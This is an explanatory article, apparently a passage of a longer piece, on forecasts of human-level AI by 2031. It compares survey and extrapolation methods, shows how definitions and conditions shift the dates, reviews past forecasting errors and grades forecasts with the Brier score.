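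Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, shows how much such progress could matter. It multiplies the odds of an event by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks recent progress is five times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2031 as if it doesn't. Then the 7% in the table becomes just over a quarter, and the 15% becomes 47%.

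The factor of five is a guess, and most of the disagreement is about what it should be. Someone who expects AI researchers to solve the remaining problems themselves might choose twenty. LeCun, who doesn't believe text alone can lead to human-level AI, would presumably choose a number much closer to one.

### Why the dates differ so much

Forecasters often disagree because they define human-level AI differently. For his review, Muehlhauser suggested a machine that could do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, sets a higher standard of performance and a much lower cost limit. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical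 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

If a worker costs $30 an hour, a machine could cost up to $300,000 an hour under Muehlhauser's definition and $150 under the institute's. A system could satisfy either definition years before the other. Only Muehlhauser's would need robots, for much of its 95%.

The wording of the question can move the date by decades, even when the machine it describes is nearly the same. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest round, carried out in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task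 better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when they were asked when every occupation could be automated, their date was 2098.

This is puzzling, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. The survey's organisers say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "task" makes people think of abilities, while "occupation" makes them picture a nurse or a judge and wonder whether anyone would accept a machine in the job.

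The gap was even larger in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people report the earlier date much more often, and proposes combining the two answers. Reporting only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" leaves out the same survey's other date, which is 56 years later.

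The survey's respondents may not be typical, either. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about AI's potential are more likely to become AI researchers.

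Panels can also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion on *Introducing LEAP*. Its AGI question similarly asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040.

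### What happens if the line continues

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of asking people for dates. The traditional method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, then work out when a computer with that much power will be affordable. Muehlhauser lists several such estimates from 2015. One implied that enough computing power already cost about $3 an hour, and another gave a date between 2042 and 2087.

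These estimates differ because the computing power of a human brain is as uncertain as that of a dog brain. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand changes the date by about twenty years, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Muehlhauser gives the method very little weight.

The newest extrapolations use AI's contribution to research. In November the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

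Lifland's group belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. One of its methods extends recent growth in AI's research judgement along a straight line and gives July or September 2027. A second extends Anthropic's own figures on how much research work it has automated and gives late 2027. A third extends people's reports of how much AI increases their output and gives mid-2028.

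The methods agree closely but aren't independent. Most rely on information from AI companies about their own work, and the METR report influenced the group more than any other source. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published version because it considered that evidence proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate. It is also based on progress in scores on well-specified tests, where AI does best.

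Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, and these put the superhuman researcher in February 2027. But a model that gave the match such a low probability may be wrong in some way that also affects the few runs that matched. The group admits it doesn't yet know what went wrong.

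### Forecasts with conditions attached

Most of these forecasts assume that nothing major interrupts progress. AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that science continues "without major negative disruption" (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). Lifland's group assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This matters because the group also urges companies to pause or slow their work. If companies took that advice and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

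A headline date that assumes a condition can be earlier than the date the forecaster expects overall. For example, someone might give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2031 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall chance by 2031 is 38% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%).

The Forecasting Research Institute's date depends on a different condition, that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Its median expert gave this an 80% chance and chose 2050 as the median year if it happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which become about 20% and 60% overall. A straight line between the overall figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the median at about 2057. This is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but it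 is closer to what most readers would take the forecast to mean.

### The forecasts that bear on 2031

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When collected | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be automated | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
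| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | One system passes the "weakly general" checklist | July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes the "general" checklist, including the model car | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 without a slowdown |
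| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

(Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events, mostly in politics. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions in late July.)

The two surveys imply a fairly low chance of human-level AI by 2031, Rohrer's date. The experts' 20% chance by 2039 implies a lower chance by 2031. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 18% by 2031. The chance for all occupations reaches 10% only in 2037. The Metaculus forecast for "general" AI is much more favourable, since its median of October 2032 implies slightly less than a 50% chance by the end of 2031.

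If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could do all office work several years before Rohrer's date. They expect their superhuman researcher to speed up the remaining progress toward human-level AI, though it would not be human-level AI itself, since it might be unable to do most other jobs.

Both surveys predate the METR report and the Riemann proof, so they can't show how their respondents would react to either. The AI blogger Zvi has since agreed, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that dates should move earlier, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now catching up with what companies had been reporting for months. Mother Jones says that even the people most worried about AI usually think extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

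In October 2026 Cybernews ran a smaller poll that bears almost directly on Rohrer's date. It questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought it was already here or expected it by October 2031.

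The result shows how much the definition can change an answer, since "a wide range" of tasks is much easier than every task or every occupation. It doesn't mean that AGI has a 66% chance, because everyone in the group could have been only slightly more confident in their answer than in the alternatives, and 103 people are a small sample. More than half of them also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

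### Too early and too late

The long record of failed predictions suggests that dates for AI are usually too early, but the last two years suggest they are too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with what had happened over about 18 months. On one measure, AI had almost reached the institute's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

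| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
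| Institute's experts, length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024, AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently 2026 |

(The hours in the fourth row are the time a human expert would need for the task.)

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that the faster progress of 2024 might fade. He also misjudged small gains in test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but the score has doubled, and another doubling or two soon produces large numbers.

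AI company leaders made the opposite mistake, though a milder one. Todd says that when they predicted something in six months, it tended to take six to 18. The AI Futures Project estimates that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but the scenario underestimated revenue. It expected the largest AI company to earn at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

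These results are a reason to suspect that the 2042 date is too late. The researchers who chose it also expected a famous mathematics problem to be solved in about 2054, which seems to have been about 28 years too late. However, software can check a proof, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about most other work. Robots didn't reach the level of a dog by 2021, and the dates of the other ten-year predictions that Olson mentioned have also passed. Recent forecasters have tended to choose dates that were too late for particular tests of software, while older ones chose dates that were too early for machines that could do everything.

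*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from a set of case studies that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project has an explicit model but still missed badly over three months. Because the project had published its probabilities, everyone could see the size of the error.

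### Keeping score

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Here are the scores for three forecasts of human-level AI by 2031. The first uses the 10% estimate that Rohrer gave Kruel for 2032, and the other two come from the constant-chance illustration.

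| Probability of arrival by 2031 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The Brier score squares the error in a forecast, so people get the best expected score by giving the probability they really believe. Lower is better. Someone who thinks the chance is 24% can expect an average score of 0.18 by giving that figure, 0.20 by saying 10% to sound cautious, and 0.24 by saying 47% to sound bold.

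A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2031, the person who said 10% will score best of the three, but someone who said 0% out of stubbornness would also score well. To find out whether a forecaster's 10% is reliable, we would need many such forecasts, about one in ten of which should come true. A person can make and check hundreds of forecasts about next month, but not hundreds of separate twenty-year forecasts, which is why short-term predictions along the way, such as next year's test scores, are so useful.

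"May" can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability. Rohrer can say he wasn't wrong whether or not human-level AI arrives by 2031. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the checkable part of a vague prediction without making it stronger or weaker than the forecaster intended. Here, that leaves only the claim that human-level AI by 2031 was possible, which no outcome in 2031 could refute.

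"Bet" is better because it implies a chance above 50%, but it could mean anything from 51% to near certainty. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2061, a 51% forecast would score 0.26 and a near-certain one almost 1. Rohrer's 10% by 2032 is the only part of his forecast for human-level AI that someone could score exactly. Even for that part, a judge would have to decide whether a machine that does all office work but can't clear a table counts as human-level, which could change his score from 0.01 to 0.81.
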